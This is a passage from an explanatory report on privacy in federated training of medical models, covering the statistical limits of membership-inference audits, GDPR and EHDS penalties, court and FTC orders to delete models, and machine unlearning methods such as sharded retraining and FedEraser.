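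The number of models also limits how large an ε an audit can establish. The table shows the maximum at 95% confidence for an attack that never guesses wrong.

| Models trained with the record | Models trained without it | Largest lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 7.9 |

An auditor who trained 20,000 models could not refute a claim of ε = 8, even if every model revealed whether the planted patient's record was in its training data. Confirming a claimed ε requires a proof about the training procedure, because an audit can only show that a small claimed value is wrong.

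### Fines and orders to delete

Under the GDPR, an authority can fine a controller up to €20 million for breaching data minimisation, or up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The Dutch tax authority was fined over applicants' citizenship, an unnecessary detail about each person. To prove that a developer used data from too many applicants, an authority would need a learning curve, which the developer has but the authority usually lacks.

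The European Health Data Space adds fines with the same maximum for extracting personal data from a secure environment or trying to re-identify patients. A company that exported a model containing memorised records could plausibly be fined. The access body can also revoke the company's permit and exclude it from health data for up to five years. In September 2026, the Commission published draft rules for a tool that would let access bodies share information on such measures, according to Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026). Member states can decide how far the fines apply to public bodies, so a public hospital may have more to fear from losing its model than from a fine.

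In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB says that authorities may order a developer to erase the part of a dataset that it processed unlawfully or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order has to be proportionate, taking into account the risk to people, the gravity of the breach and the cost of compliance. An authority may also consider whether the developer could remedy the breach by retraining. An order to retrain is easy to justify if the hospitals can do it on 6,000 patients in an afternoon, but an order to destroy a model that cost millions because of a few hundred records would be much harder to defend.

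If an unlawfully trained model still contains personal data, the legality of using it later depends on who uses it. If the hospitals that trained it keep using it and rely on legitimate interests, the earlier breach counts against them in the balancing test. If they pass it to a clinic, the clinic has to make an appropriate check that the hospitals didn't develop it unlawfully, for example by asking where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. The riskier the clinic's use, the more thorough the check should be.

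This part of the opinion deals only with training that had no legal basis. Using too much data may fall into that category, because most legal bases cover only necessary processing. Hospitals that rely on legitimate interests or a public task may therefore have no legal basis for the 4,000 extra records. If the patients had consented, the extra records would breach only the minimisation rule, and the opinion would give little guidance on what should happen to the model.

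Authorities and campaigners have so far had mixed results in court. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025. Ireland's authority got faster results in August 2024, when it went to the High Court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop using the disputed posts, and the case ended the next month without a ruling on whether the training was lawful.

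In May 2025, the higher regional court in Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court found that training needs large amounts of data and that no less intrusive means would be equally effective. Under that test, an adequate but less effective alternative would not have been enough. The ruling was final, but it came in urgent proceedings, which involve only a provisional examination, so it doesn't settle the question for other courts.

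In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has obtained several orders requiring companies to delete models. Everalbum, a photo storage company, agreed in 2021 to delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos. The company formerly called Weight Watchers had to delete models derived from children's data in 2022, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete models based on customers' faces in 2023. All three companies settled, so the cases didn't test whether the FTC could force deletion on a company that contested it. The orders are still a stronger deterrent than many fines, because a company can treat a fine as a business expense and keep its product.

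### Removing one patient from a model

A patient who asks for erasure wants a model that no longer reflects her record. **Machine unlearning** methods try to produce the model the hospitals would have had without her record. The reliable method is to delete the record and retrain the model from scratch.

Retraining can take less computation if the developer prepares for it. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues divide the training data into groups, train a separate model on each and combine the predictions by vote. With 20 groups of 500 patients, one deletion means retraining one small model. If 50 randomly chosen patients ask for deletion at once, an average of between 18 and 19 models must be retrained, so little of the saving remains. Each model also learns from only 500 patients. In a federation, the natural groups would be the hospitals, but training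 a separate model at each of the four would lose most of the benefit of training together.

Ordinary federated learning offers no such shortcut. With secure aggregation, the server never sees the individual updates from the patient's hospital, so it can't subtract them. Even if it could, her influence would remain, because every hospital computed its later updates from a model that her record had already influenced. Retraining requires all the hospitals to take part again, including any that have since left.

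*FedEraser* (2021) is a compromise for removing a whole participant. The server stores past updates, and the remaining participants do a little new training to correct them, which is about four times as fast as starting again. But the stored updates are a risk, because someone who obtains them can try gradient inversion. Other methods quickly adjust the finished weights to cancel the effect of particular records, but it is difficult to show that they worked. The usual test is another membership inference attack, and a failed attack proves little, as in an audit.

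Deleting a record can also draw attention to the person who requested it, because anyone who kept the old model can compare it with the new one, and the difference depends on the deleted record. Hospitals should therefore retrain at fixed intervals, each time removing the records of everyone who has asked since the last retraining. This also takes less computation than retraining after every request.

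Differential privacy makes unlearning less urgent. If the hospitals trained at ε = 1 per patient, the existing model is already almost as likely to have come from training without the patient who asks to be erased. But for ten patients who ask together, the limit rises to about 11.6, the same as for one patient with ten records, and the guarantee becomes weak. Erasure also uses up the privacy budget of the patients who stay, because a retrained model is another release computed from their records. With a budget of 3 and a loss of 1 per model, the hospitals could retrain only twice before using it up.
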